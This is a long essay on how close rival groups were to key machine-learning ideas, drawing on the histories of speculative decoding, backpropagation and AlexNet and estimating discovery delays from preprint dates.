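These groups were independent only in a limited sense, because they had the same parts to work with. Convolutional networks had proved effective on images in 2012, and *Show and Tell* cites *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, a paper from earlier in 2014 on using recurrent networks for translation. Mao and colleagues and the Stanford pair also tested their systems on two of the same collections of captioned photographs. Ogburn and Thomas described the same situation with the electric railway.

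The last case, speculative decoding, makes language models write faster without changing what they write. A large model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the computer has to move all the model's weights through memory. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model first drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once, which takes little longer than producing one. If the large model gives a drafted token probability P and the small model gives it probability D, the procedure accepts the token with probability

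min(1, P/D)

If the procedure rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the large model than under the small one, in proportion to the difference. Suppose the small model proposes "cat" 50% of the time and the large model would choose it 40% of the time. The procedure then keeps 80% of those proposals, so "cat" appears 40% of the time, as it would with the large model alone.

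In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) made a model with 11 billion weights run two to three times faster in this way. About three months later, in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) reported a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on a model with 70 billion weights. Both papers use the same acceptance rule, with the model labels p and q swapped. Chen and colleagues wrote that they had worked independently on the same core idea.

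The first paper may have influenced at least the writing of the second. Both groups use the name "speculative sampling", Leviathan and colleagues for the acceptance rule and Chen and colleagues for the whole method. Each group may have adapted the name from speculative execution, a well-known technique in processor design, but Chen and colleagues had read the earlier paper by the time they published and could have taken the name from it. Even if they did, they need not have taken the method, since they had trained a special drafting model with 4 billion weights, which would have been hard, though not impossible, to plan, train and test in the time since the first preprint.

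| Idea | First preprint | Next preprint | Calendar months apart | What the authors wrote about each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Kingma and Welling, December 2013 | Rezende and colleagues, January 2014 | 1 | "developed independently of ours"; "developed simultaneously" |
| Gumbel-softmax, or Concrete distribution | Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues, both November 2016 | (same month) | 0 | "independently discovered"; "concurrently considered" |
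| Image captioning | Mao and colleagues, October 2014 | *Show and Tell*, November 2014 | 1 | The later paper cites the earlier one |
| Speculative decoding | Leviathan and colleagues, November 2022 | Chen and colleagues, February 2023 | 3 | "an independent implementation"; "concurrently and independently" |

The average gap is 1.25 months. This counts calendar months, so preprints counted as one month apart could be a day or nearly two months apart, but the average could not exceed 2.25 months. If the four ideas share one hazard rate, the 95% interval for the mean delay runs from about 0.6 to 4.6 months. Even if the mean delay were 4.6 months, somebody else would publish such an idea within a year 93% of the time.

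That is a startling contrast with Clancy's 33 to 50 years, and most of it comes from how the table was put together.

### Which way the errors go

The table includes only ideas that at least two groups published within a few months of each other. It omits ideas that no second group was close to finding, such as those that would have taken another group ten years. This makes the estimated delay too short, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not correct this.

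Suppose that people notice a pair as concurrent only if the two papers appear within six months of each other. If the true mean delay is one year, the noticed pairs will be 2.75 months apart on average. If it is ten years, the average will be 2.98 months. No one could distinguish these two cases from the gaps in any realistic collection of pairs. The share of ideas that have a second paper within six months differs much more, at 39% when the mean delay is one year and 5% when it is ten.

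A sound estimate therefore has to include the ideas that only one group published. With a constant rate, the best estimate is

h = (number of second discoveries) / (total time spent waiting for one)

where the total includes the waits that ended without a second discovery. Imagine a list of 100 comparable ideas. Four of them are the ones in the table, with five months of waiting between them. For each of the other 96, suppose that rivals had three months in which they could have finished before news of the first paper reached them, and that none did. The total is 5 + 96 × 3 = 293 months, with four second discoveries, so the mean delay is 73 months, or about six years. The figures of 100 ideas and three months are invented, but the example shows how much the answer depends on ideas that a table of pairs leaves out.

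The error runs in the opposite direction when rivals give up after seeing a competitor's preprint, because it then looks as though nobody else was close to the idea. Clancy describes some evidence of this effect from a change in American patent law. From 2000 the patent office began to disclose most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, sometimes years later. Lück and colleagues found that early disclosure led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. If those overlaps were reinventions, disclosure prevented some of them. The effect may well be larger in machine learning, where people read new preprints far more eagerly than inventors read patent applications.

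The second group can also hear about an idea before the first paper appears. From a talk, a reviewer or a shared adviser, they may learn the method, or only that somebody has got something to work. Either makes the second paper come sooner than it would have without the first group, so the gap between the papers underestimates the delay.

In two of the four cases, the idea could plausibly have travelled from one group to the other. Jang and colleagues did their work at Google Brain and Maddison and colleagues did theirs mainly at DeepMind, and Alphabet owned both laboratories. It also owned Google Research and DeepMind, where the two groups behind speculative decoding worked. Leviathan and colleagues thank Reiner Pope, and Chen and colleagues cite his work on running large models efficiently. None of this is evidence that the idea did travel between the groups, and the authors' accounts count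 against it. But authors cannot always know where a hint came from, and the first group in a pair cannot inspect the second group's notebooks.

The common employer also matters if one imagines removing something larger than a paper, such as a laboratory. Speculative decoding would have arrived about three months later without the preprint by Leviathan and colleagues. But if Alphabet's laboratories had not existed, neither paper would have been written, and the gap between them can't be used to estimate how long the field would have waited for a third group. Removing one person can also affect more than one paper. For their noise recipe, Jang and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Maddison and two other colleagues. If Maddison had gone into a different field, Jang and colleagues would have lacked that source, though other people had known the recipe for decades.

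Competition makes gaps shorter too. A group that sees a rival's preprint may post its own within days, with experiments missing, to show that it was already working on the same thing. Without the rival, it would have taken longer and perhaps published something better. A rival's preprint can also lengthen the gap, if the second group adds comparisons or looks for a way to set its work apart. Chen and colleagues, for example, stress their focus on large models spread over many chips. If they added any of that because they had read the first paper, reading it may have delayed their own.

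The date of a preprint is also a poor guide to the date of the idea. One group may post as soon as the first experiment works, while another may wait a year for its employer's permission. Conference deadlines bring dates together, since many groups post a paper when they submit it. Two groups that had the same idea eight months apart can post in the same week. For a particular pair, the gap between preprints can be longer or shorter than the gap between ideas, but deadlines will tend to produce many very short gaps.

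Even with exact dates, assuming a constant rate of discovery can give the wrong estimate. Speculative decoding had a forerunner in 2018, when Mitchell Stern and colleagues had a model draft several tokens at once and then check them. Their method worked only if the model always chose its most probable token, and it required extra training. Nobody removed those limits for about four years, and then two groups did so three months apart. If the rate had been constant with a mean wait of four years, the chance of a second paper within three months would have been about 6%. The rate more likely rose as language models grew and the cost of running them became a pressing problem. A short gap therefore shows how close rivals were when the first paper appeared, but the idea might still have taken a long time to find if people had started looking for it in 2018.

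### Records that would give better estimates

Submission records like those Hill and Stein used for proteins would account for the missing ideas and some of the missing rivals. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the papers that conferences receive, including those they reject, with their submission dates. A researcher would start from a list of important ideas, chosen without regard to whether more than one group found them, and then search the submissions of the preceding months for rivals. Because the list would include ideas that had no rivals, the waiting times could go into the formula above without the table's bias.

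Dated code would help with the timing. Programmers usually save their work in systems that record every change, and these records can show when a group first ran an experiment, which may be long before it wrote a paper. They can also show whether the second group had a working version before the first group's preprint appeared. For speculative decoding, a DeepMind code record from before November 2022 that contained the acceptance rule would settle whether the two discoveries were independent. Such records belong to the companies, which seldom release them.

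Work that people abandoned is the hardest evidence to collect. Researchers could write to specialists a few weeks after an important preprint appears and ask whether they had been working on the same idea, what they had finished and whether they could show a draft. If the closest group had four months of work left, four months would be a reasonable first estimate of the delay for an idea that otherwise looks like a singleton. Researchers would need to check the answers against drafts and code, because people who have just read a solution easily convince themselves that they had nearly found it.

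## Why was backpropagation invented several times?

Backpropagation had at least as many independent discoverers as image captioning, but their discoveries span about 25 years instead of a few months. Many of them had no interest in neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt and Bernard Widrow badly wanted such a method but never found it. The people who made it famous in 1986 had spent much of the previous three years avoiding it.

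### How the backward pass works

An example network has one input, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. The input is x = 2. The hidden units have weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.5, which give totals of 1 and 3. Both use a function f that leaves positive totals unchanged, so their outputs are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3. The output unit has weights v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 1 and adds its weighted inputs, so y = 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If the right answer is 4 and the error is E = ½(y − 4)², then E = 0.5.

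The backward pass starts at the error. A slight rise in y changes E at the rate y − 4 = 1. Every other slope follows by multiplying the slopes along the way, which is the chain rule of calculus:

∂E/∂v₁ = 1 × h₁ = 1, and ∂E/∂v₂ = 1 × h₂ = 3

∂E/∂h₁ = 1 × v₁ = 2, and ∂E/∂h₂ = 1 × v₂ = 1

∂E/∂w₁ = 2 × f′ × x = 4, and ∂E/∂w₂ = 1 × f′ × x = 2

Here f′ is the slope of f, which is 1 for positive totals. We can check the slope for w₁ by raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 and running the network again. The output becomes 5.04 and the error becomes 0.5408, so the error rises by about 4 times the increase in w₁. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 roughly halves the error, to 0.25.

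Nudging gives the right answer too, but it takes an extra run of the network for every weight. The backward pass takes less computation because it reuses its results. If the first hidden unit had a thousand inputs, its slope of 2 would be computed once and used for all thousand weights. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that computing all the slopes takes about three times as many multiplications as a single run, however many weights there are. NETtalk, a well-known network of the 1980s, had 18,629 weights, so nudging would have taken 18,629 extra runs for each example. But the backward pass needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the forward run.

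Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once experimented with a "jitters machine" that estimated one slope at a time by making small changes. Liu's *Backstory of backpropagation* quotes a colleague who recalled that the machine's failure turned Minsky against neural networks.

The method also needs an f whose slope is usually nonzero. Hidden units that can only output 0 or 1 have the same problem as a network that has to choose a word. Their f′ is almost always zero, so the slopes for w₁ and w₂ are also zero and the hidden units learn nothing.

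### Rockets and rounding errors

In control theory, the engineering of steering systems over time, the method came from problems such as flying a rocket. An engineer chooses the thrust at every moment and wants to know how slightly changing each choice would affect the end of the flight. The rocket's state at each moment depends on its state just before, much as each layer of a network depends on the previous one. Henry Kelley's *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths* (1960) and a 1961 paper by Arthur Bryson developed a continuous version of backpropagation for such problems, and in 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived it from the chain rule alone. The computer scientist Michael Jordan, quoted in a Hacker News thread, has written that engineers used the method early on to plan the Apollo spacecraft's thrusts, though the person who started the thread could not find the original work. Liu works through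 the equations and argues that they lead almost inevitably to backpropagation.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, was working on a different problem, rounding error. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so each step of a long calculation can add a tiny error, and he wanted to know how much each one changes the final result. Mathematically, this is the same as asking how much each weight changes a network's error. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa thought of the solution in a Copenhagen park in 1970. It works for any calculation built from simple differentiable steps, and specialists now call it the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes backpropagation as essentially this method applied to a network and its error.

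Linnainmaa described backpropagation in his Finnish-language master's thesis and published some of the results in English in 1976. He did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and few people responded until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. By then Linnainmaa had moved into artificial intelligence, where he worked on simulating and optimising transport systems.

Griewank names several others who found the method. Ostrowski used it for models of chemical processes, Hachtel and colleagues used it for electronic circuits, and Bernt Speelpenning reached it in 1980 through work on compilers. Griewank found it himself in the summer of 1987, a year after the famous paper on neural networks appeared in *Nature*. A colleague had challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about the same amount of computation as the function itself.

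### The people who wanted to train networks

Rosenblatt, who built the best-known neural networks of the late 1950s, described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in his 1962 book. It used rules of thumb to send error signals back to the hidden units, because his units output 0 or 1 and had no useful slopes. Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single unit by gradient descent, then tried for years to train two layers with the same kind of units and failed. Widrow later said that they "would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop".

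In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari proposed training multilayer networks by gradient descent in 1967. How much of backpropagation he had is disputed, since gradient descent can use slopes computed by slower methods. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years to get early inventors more credit, thinks highly of Amari's work. But in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he credits a 1982 paper by Paul Werbos with the first published application of backpropagation to neural networks.

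Werbos had the idea for backpropagation around 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard. By his own account, he got it by turning Sigmund Freud's "psychic energy" into mathematics. In Freud's scheme, if A causes B, an emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the link. Backpropagation passes a slope back through a weight in the same way. Werbos had also studied some control theory, which may have influenced him more than he remembers.

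Werbos's thesis committee at Harvard was sceptical. One member, Larry Ho, had written a textbook on control theory with Bryson and should have been better placed than almost anyone to recognise the method. Minsky declined to support Werbos because "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator". When Werbos cut the proposal down to the algorithm alone, the committee told him that it would work but was too trivial for a Harvard thesis. He got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to fit a model for forecasting nationalism. This account comes from an interview that Werbos gave about 20 years later, which includes only his side. But Laveen Kanal, a researcher in pattern recognition, has confirmed that Werbos lent him the thesis in 1975 and that it got buried on his desk. Nothing in its title, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, suggested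 neural networks.

Three people then found the method within about four years. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, derived it in 1982 by extending Widrow's rule for a single layer. David Parker described his version in a 1982 invention report, *Learning logic*, and again in February 1985 in an MIT report, *Learning-Logic*, which presented it both as a model of the brain's cortex and as a way to build circuits that learn. Yann LeCun presented a related scheme, in French, at a Paris conference in June 1985. Rumelhart published last, in September 1985, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a report written with Hinton and Williams. Their *Nature* paper followed in 1986. In the book chapter that grew out of the report, they acknowledge that Parker derived the method independently and call LeCun's scheme "roughly similar".

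### Who deserves the credit?

The control theorists and Linnainmaa have the best claim to the general method, and Werbos has the best claim to its use on neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams can claim credit for showing what hidden units can learn. The standard test was to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit cannot do this, because if either input alone is enough to switch it on, both together will switch it on too. A network with hidden units can, and theirs learned to. Another network in the *Nature* paper learned who was related to whom in two family trees. Its inputs did not specify which generation each person belonged to, but some of its hidden units came to represent generation.

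Schmidhuber's case is mainly about the first two achievements. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he traces gradient descent in multi-stage systems back to the control theorists of the early 1960s and credits Linnainmaa with the modern, efficient form. He accepts that popularisers deserve credit for popularising, but insists that anyone who reinvents something and later learns of the earlier work must say so. In his critique, he complains that Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio failed to do this in a 2015 survey of deep learning, which cited their own papers on backpropagation and a few others, but not those of its inventors.

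When Schmidhuber objected to another award in 2020, Hinton conceded most of the facts. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes his reply that he had never claimed the invention, that Rumelhart found it independently "long after people in other fields", and that he and his colleagues had not cited earlier inventors because they did not know the history. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he thought this demonstration had made it popular. Ignorance of the history is a fair excuse for the missing citations in 1986, but Schmidhuber is right that it is a poor one for a survey written in 2015, when the history was no longer hard to find.

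The argument resumed when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams as having "reinvented" the scheme and cites both Linnainmaa and Werbos, but puts more weight on the trio's demonstration. The prize also honours Hinton for other work, including the Boltzmann machine, a different kind of network with its own learning rule. In March 2025, in a mailing-list thread called *IAIFI Research Panel*, Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" and accused the two laureates of republishing methods by Amari and by Alexey Ivakhnenko, who had trained deep networks in Ukraine from 1965 by a different procedure.

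Rumelhart worked out backpropagation himself rather than plagiarizing it. He pretended that his units were linear, derived the rule for that case, and then put the curved functions back in. Someone copying Werbos or Linnainmaa would have had no reason to take such a roundabout route. In 1995, Rumelhart said that he had had no idea of Werbos's work and counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries, including Amari's.

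Others objected on behalf of the earlier discoverers. Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* includes the argument that Werbos marketed his work badly, but that promoting a discovery does not make someone its discoverer, just as Voltaire did not discover Newton's laws by promoting them. Stephen Grossberg's *The Nobel Prizes in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton for Models They Did Not Discover* lists Amari, Werbos and Parker as earlier discoverers. Werbos recalls Grossberg telling him in the early 1970s that his work was either wrong or already done.

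Rumelhart and Hinton had not read Werbos, so his work could hardly have enabled theirs. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*, calls the work of Werbos and Amari critical to enabling Hinton's advances, which makes the history sound more cumulative than it was.

### Why did it take until 1986?

Slow computers can explain why backpropagation looked unpromising, but not why nobody tried it on a small problem. Minsky said in a 1991 interview that the method typically needed 100,000 repetitions and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. This is plausible for a network like NETtalk, but the demonstration with two inputs can be solved by a network with nine adjustable numbers, for which a forward and backward pass takes roughly 100 operations. At that rate, 100,000 repetitions take ten million operations,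 which the IBM 7094 that the Helsinki department used for heavy jobs could have done in a few minutes.

The separation between fields explains more. Engineers were working on steering rockets and Linnainmaa on estimating rounding errors, so neither had any reason to think about neurons. Griewank's rediscovery in 1987, even after backpropagation had become famous, shows how little researchers heard about work in other fields. But separation doesn't explain everything, since Ho saw the method applied to networks and still doubted it.

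Another possible factor was the low standing of neural networks after 1969, when a book by Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of networks without trainable hidden layers. The Nobel Committee for Physics blames the book for a pause in funding. Minsky called that story a myth and said the real problem was a lack of good ideas. The book probably made it harder for Werbos to find a supporter, and Kanal wondered whether he himself had been too "tuned away" from neural networks to notice Werbos's thesis. But the book can't explain why Rosenblatt and Widrow failed, because they had tried years before it came out.

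Their failure had more to do with what they believed about neurons. Rosenblatt had discussed units with continuous outputs in his book, so the missing idea was available, but most researchers assumed that a neuron either fires or does not. This belief persisted into the mid-1980s, when Hinton asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation and everyone refused, partly because they thought real neurons could not send each other continuous values.

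Hinton had been just as hard to persuade. When Rumelhart showed him the method in 1982, he replied that it would get stuck in local minima, places where every small change makes the error worse although a better solution exists further away. He worked on Boltzmann machines instead, and Rumelhart tried other methods too. Terrence Sejnowski, Hinton's collaborator, tried backpropagation in 1983 and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine. Hinton came back to it only after more than a year of trying to make Boltzmann machines work well. He wrote the program in a weekend and nearly gave up again because the hidden units had not found the solution he expected, but then he noticed that the error was zero.

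Even the people who had the algorithm, the computers and an interest in neural networks needed about three years to see what the algorithm could do. The lack of a clear demonstration therefore best explains the last part of the delay. The separation between fields, combined with the use of units that output only 0 or 1, better explains the delay in the 1960s.

### How long would the field have waited without the 1986 paper?

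Without the *Nature* paper, backpropagation would have been published no later, since Parker had published his version 20 months earlier. Little else would have changed either, because Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had already circulated their technical report and had a chapter in a widely read book. More would have changed if Rumelhart had never taken up neural networks. Hinton and Sejnowski both learned of backpropagation from him, so there would have been no report, chapter or *Nature* paper, and probably no NETtalk.

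Parker and LeCun would remain, and so would the conditions that had made discovery more likely. Interest in neural networks was growing, computers were getting cheaper, and more people were looking for a way to train hidden units. Counting Amari, five people or groups applied something like backpropagation to networks between 1960 and 1985, three of them in the last four years. If the rate had been constant, the chance of so many falling in those four years would have been about 3%. The true chance is higher, because the four-year window was chosen after looking at the dates.

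Without Rumelhart's group, the field would have lacked a convincing demonstration of backpropagation. The group took about three years to get from the algorithm to a convincing set of experiments. If LeCun had needed as long, he would have finished in mid-1988, a little under two years after the *Nature* paper. He did publish work in 1989 that used backpropagation to train convolutional networks on images, but by then he knew the group's work, so that date is not independent evidence of how long he would have taken without it.

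A reasonable guess is that adoption would have been delayed by one to five years, most likely two. Two years could be too short. If that were enough time, Parker, who had his version by 1982, should have won the field over by 1985, but he did not. LeCun's 1985 scheme was only roughly similar to the final form, and he might have needed more time to get there. Werbos's method went largely unnoticed for more than a decade, but he was promoting it when few people wanted to train neural networks, and by 1985 several groups did.

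## Was the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition bound to happen?

LeCun's convolutional networks of 1989 could read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using his technology to process cheques. But neural networks did badly on larger, more complicated pictures, and for the next fifteen years most computer vision specialists ignored them. In autumn 2012 a convolutional network named AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest with about 40% fewer errors than the runner-up. After that, the share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks rose from almost none to almost all.

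Most of AlexNet's parts were old, and other laboratories could get nearly all of them. In that respect it resembles Ogburn and Thomas's electric railway. But the contest records list no other team that used a neural network.

### What AlexNet was

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with eight layers of weights. The first five layers are convolutional, and in the last three, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The network has 650,000 units and 60 million weights.

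The network's input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 96 small filters over the picture, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it needs only about 35,000 weights. It would need about 38 billion if every unit had its own weight for every number in the picture.

Krizhevsky trained the network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. He ran it through them about 90 times, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Nvidia sold these cards to video game players for about $500 each. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

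AlexNet's units used a simple function that replaces negative totals with zero. With this function, a smaller test network needed only a sixth of the training steps it took with an older, S-shaped one. Even 1.2 million pictures were too few for 60 million weights, so the team enlarged the set by taking random patches of each picture and mirroring them. They also used dropout, a new method that switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half every time the network trains on a picture, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

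Contestants had five guesses for each picture, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. A single AlexNet got 18.2% of the pictures wrong. One of the team's two entries averaged the predictions of five similar networks, trained only on the pictures the organisers supplied, and had an error rate of 16.4%. The other added two networks that had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures, which lowered the error to 15.3%. Krizhevsky and colleagues quote the lower figure in their summary, but 16.4% is better for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on extra data. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%. The organisers later published an analysis on the ImageNet website, where they found that AlexNet did better than the Tokyo system in nearly all categories.

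With a margin that wide, a cruder network could have won too. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much the error rose when they simplified theirs. Halving the number of filters, which made the network small enough for one card, raised the error by 1.2 points. Removing a step that evens out the strength of neighbouring filters' outputs also raised it by 1.2 points, and using an older way of shrinking the picture between layers raised it by 0.3. If these effects add up, a single network with all three changes would have had an error rate of about 21%, still five points lower than Tokyo's. But a rival could not have skipped everything, because without dropout or the extra patches, the network largely memorised its training pictures.

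### Where the parts came from

Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed a network with a similar layout by 1980, and LeCun trained one with backpropagation in 1989. The main difference between LeCun's network and AlexNet was size. His training set had 7,291 pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. AlexNet's had about 165 times as many, each with nearly 600 times as many numbers.

Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft trained convolutional networks on a GPU in 2006, when programmers still had to express such calculations as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs to do calculations other than graphics. Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford used GPUs in 2009 to train large networks of another type, and ImageNet came out the same year.

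Hinton's group supplied two of the remaining parts. He and Vinod Nair recommended the simple function for deep networks in 2010, although LeCun's group had reported good results with a related one in 2009. The second, dropout, was the only important part not available until 2012. A laboratory with a good gaming graphics card and a capable programmer could therefore have attempted something close to AlexNet from about 2010.

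### The dataset and the chips

ImageNet exists because Fei-Fei Li, then a young professor at Princeton, ignored a lot of advice. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* retells the story from her memoir. As a doctoral student, Li had built a collection of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and seen that algorithms did better with larger and more varied data. In 2007 she set out to cover every kind of object people commonly encounter. She took about 22,000 countable nouns from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words.

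She planned to find candidate pictures with Google's image search and pay students to check them. She and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Then she heard of Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon had launched a couple of years earlier, where people around the world do small tasks for pay. Using it cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures.

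A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". Most researchers worked with small datasets, and many doubted that existing algorithms would gain much from millions of pictures. The project nearly used up her laboratory's money. When she presented it in 2009, the conference gave her a poster instead of a talk. She started the contest in 2010 to attract interest, and eleven teams took part. Fewer entered in 2011, the winner was only slightly better than the previous year's, and Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

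No other group was close to producing a dataset like ImageNet. Most of the older collections that Krizhevsky and colleagues list had tens of thousands of labelled pictures, and LabelMe, the other large new one, had hundreds of thousands. But ImageNet could hardly have come much earlier, because labelling 14 million pictures before Mechanical Turk would have taken far more time or money.

Nvidia also met with doubt when it spent billions on making its chips programmable. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, believed that scientists would want GPUs for work such as weather simulation, and had not been thinking of neural networks. Investors disliked the expense. By the end of 2008 the share price had fallen by 70%, though the financial crisis accounts for some of that. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

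CUDA made programming GPUs much easier, which mattered when so few people wanted to train neural networks. But Understanding AI's claim that AlexNet would not have been possible without CUDA is too strong, because Chellapilla's group had managed without it. OpenCL, a similar system supported by several companies, also appeared within two years of CUDA, though its designers had CUDA's example to follow.

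Hinton was one of them. In an interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, he recalls telling about a thousand researchers at a 2009 conference to buy Nvidia's cards because their programs would run about thirty times faster. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company refused.

### Other groups with the same tools

The group with the most similar method was Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, where Dan Cireşan and others were training convolutional networks on GPUs. Their networks won four image recognition contests in 2011 and 2012. Hsu points out that these contests used smaller datasets and that winning them did not persuade the rest of the field. Still, the group had the right kind of network, the right hardware and a habit of entering contests, although it had not turned to ImageNet.

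Krizhevsky's work was not fully independent of Cireşan's. The AlexNet paper cites two papers by the Swiss group, one of them from early 2011, and notes that its own two-GPU design somewhat resembles theirs. But Krizhevsky had already written his own GPU program for small images before starting on ImageNet. The two groups probably arrived at GPU-trained convolutional networks separately and then followed each other's work.

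Speech recognition had a similar breakthrough three years earlier. In 2009 Hinton's group used a GPU to train a deep network for acoustic modelling, the part of a speech system that matches short stretches of sound to the sounds of a language. It did slightly better than the best existing technology. By Hinton's account, the speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google then all switched to neural networks, and by 2010 it was clear that this was the right approach. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had wanted a way to compare speech systems, so speech researchers had millions of labelled examples long before ImageNet provided them for computer vision.

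The companies had adopted deep networks for speech recognition well before AlexNet, so several large laboratories already employed people who knew how to train them. This is poor evidence of independent discovery, because those laboratories changed course after seeing the results from Toronto. A speech group would also still have needed a reason to try image recognition.

### Was anyone else training such a network on ImageNet?

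The official ImageNet results for 2012 list six teams in the main classification task. Only AlexNet's team used a neural network. The other five computed hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of edges in small patches, condensed them into one long list of numbers per picture, and trained a simple classifier on the lists. The best entries from Tokyo, Oxford and a French group had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. The close race in 2012 was therefore between teams using much the same older method.

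A list of entries omits anyone who tried and did not finish. Hinton told Mitchell about one near miss. He said that as soon as ImageNet appeared, LeCun saw that a neural network could win. LeCun tried to get students and postdocs in his laboratory to do it, but they "all declined". This is Hinton's memory of events in someone else's laboratory, but the story makes his own achievement look less special, which is a reason to believe it.

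The reluctance of LeCun's students is understandable. Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* quotes Bengio on the late 1990s and early 2000s, when he had to "twist my students' arms" because they feared that journals and conferences would reject papers on neural networks. Hinton recalls that even around 2012, his own department refused to hire one of his best former students because it thought it had enough people in neural networks.

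The Toronto group might also have missed the breakthrough, as LeCun's laboratory did, if Sutskever had been less insistent. Hinton says he did not really want to work on ImageNet, but Sutskever did. Hinton's summary for Hsu begins, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky in 2011, and Krizhevsky then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network.

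At Google, Quoc Le and colleagues did train a very large network and test it on ImageNet in 2012. It had about a billion weights and learned mostly from ten million unlabelled pictures taken from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores. Le's team then trained it further with ImageNet's labels. This was the nearest thing to a rival to AlexNet, but it relied mainly on unlabelled data and, unlike a convolutional network, did not apply the same filters at every position. It was also much less accurate. On a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, AlexNet's first guess was right 33% of the time, and the best other published result was 22%.

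Others caught up quickly, which is further evidence that the skills were common enough. Andrew Zisserman and Karen Simonyan, who had been on the Oxford team in 2012, switched to neural networks, and Hinton admits that after about a year they were making better ones than his group. A network from LeCun's laboratory was among the winners of the 2013 contest. But these groups had the AlexNet paper to guide them, and Krizhevsky had released his GPU code. A group without either would have taken longer and, above all, would have had to believe that the attempt was worthwhile.

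### How far ahead of the trend was it?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how many years of ordinary progress AlexNet was worth, as part of a search for technologies that jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend. It found that AlexNet did not jump that far ahead.

The best error rate in the contest fell 2.4 points in a year, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points, to 16.4%, in 2012. At the earlier pace, that drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

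A fixed number of points per year is not a very natural trend, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, and with 1 divided by the error rate, which gives six.

All three figures depend on a trend line through only two points, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the earlier curve is "entirely ambiguous". The 2012 runner-up's score shows how fragile the result is. Without AlexNet, the best error rate would have fallen from 28.2% to the runner-up's 26.2% in two years, or one point a year. AlexNet beat the runner-up by 9.8 points, so at that rate it was almost ten years ahead.

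The size of a jump also doesn't determine how long someone else would have taken to make it. Five groups might all have been a month away from the same large jump, or only one group might have been close to a small one. The three to six years are better read as an estimate of how long the older methods would have needed to reach 16.4%. That estimate assumes they kept improving as they had from 2010 to 2011, and by 2012 there was little sign of that.

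### Did computing power set the pace?

Andrej Karpathy, who later wrote one of the image-captioning papers with Li, thinks the pace of deep learning has depended mainly on hardware and software. For *Deep Neural Nets*, he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network 33 years later with modern tools. According to *深度神经网络*, a summary of his post in Chinese and English, training was about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. When he added modern training methods, including dropout, the error rate on new digits fell by 60%.

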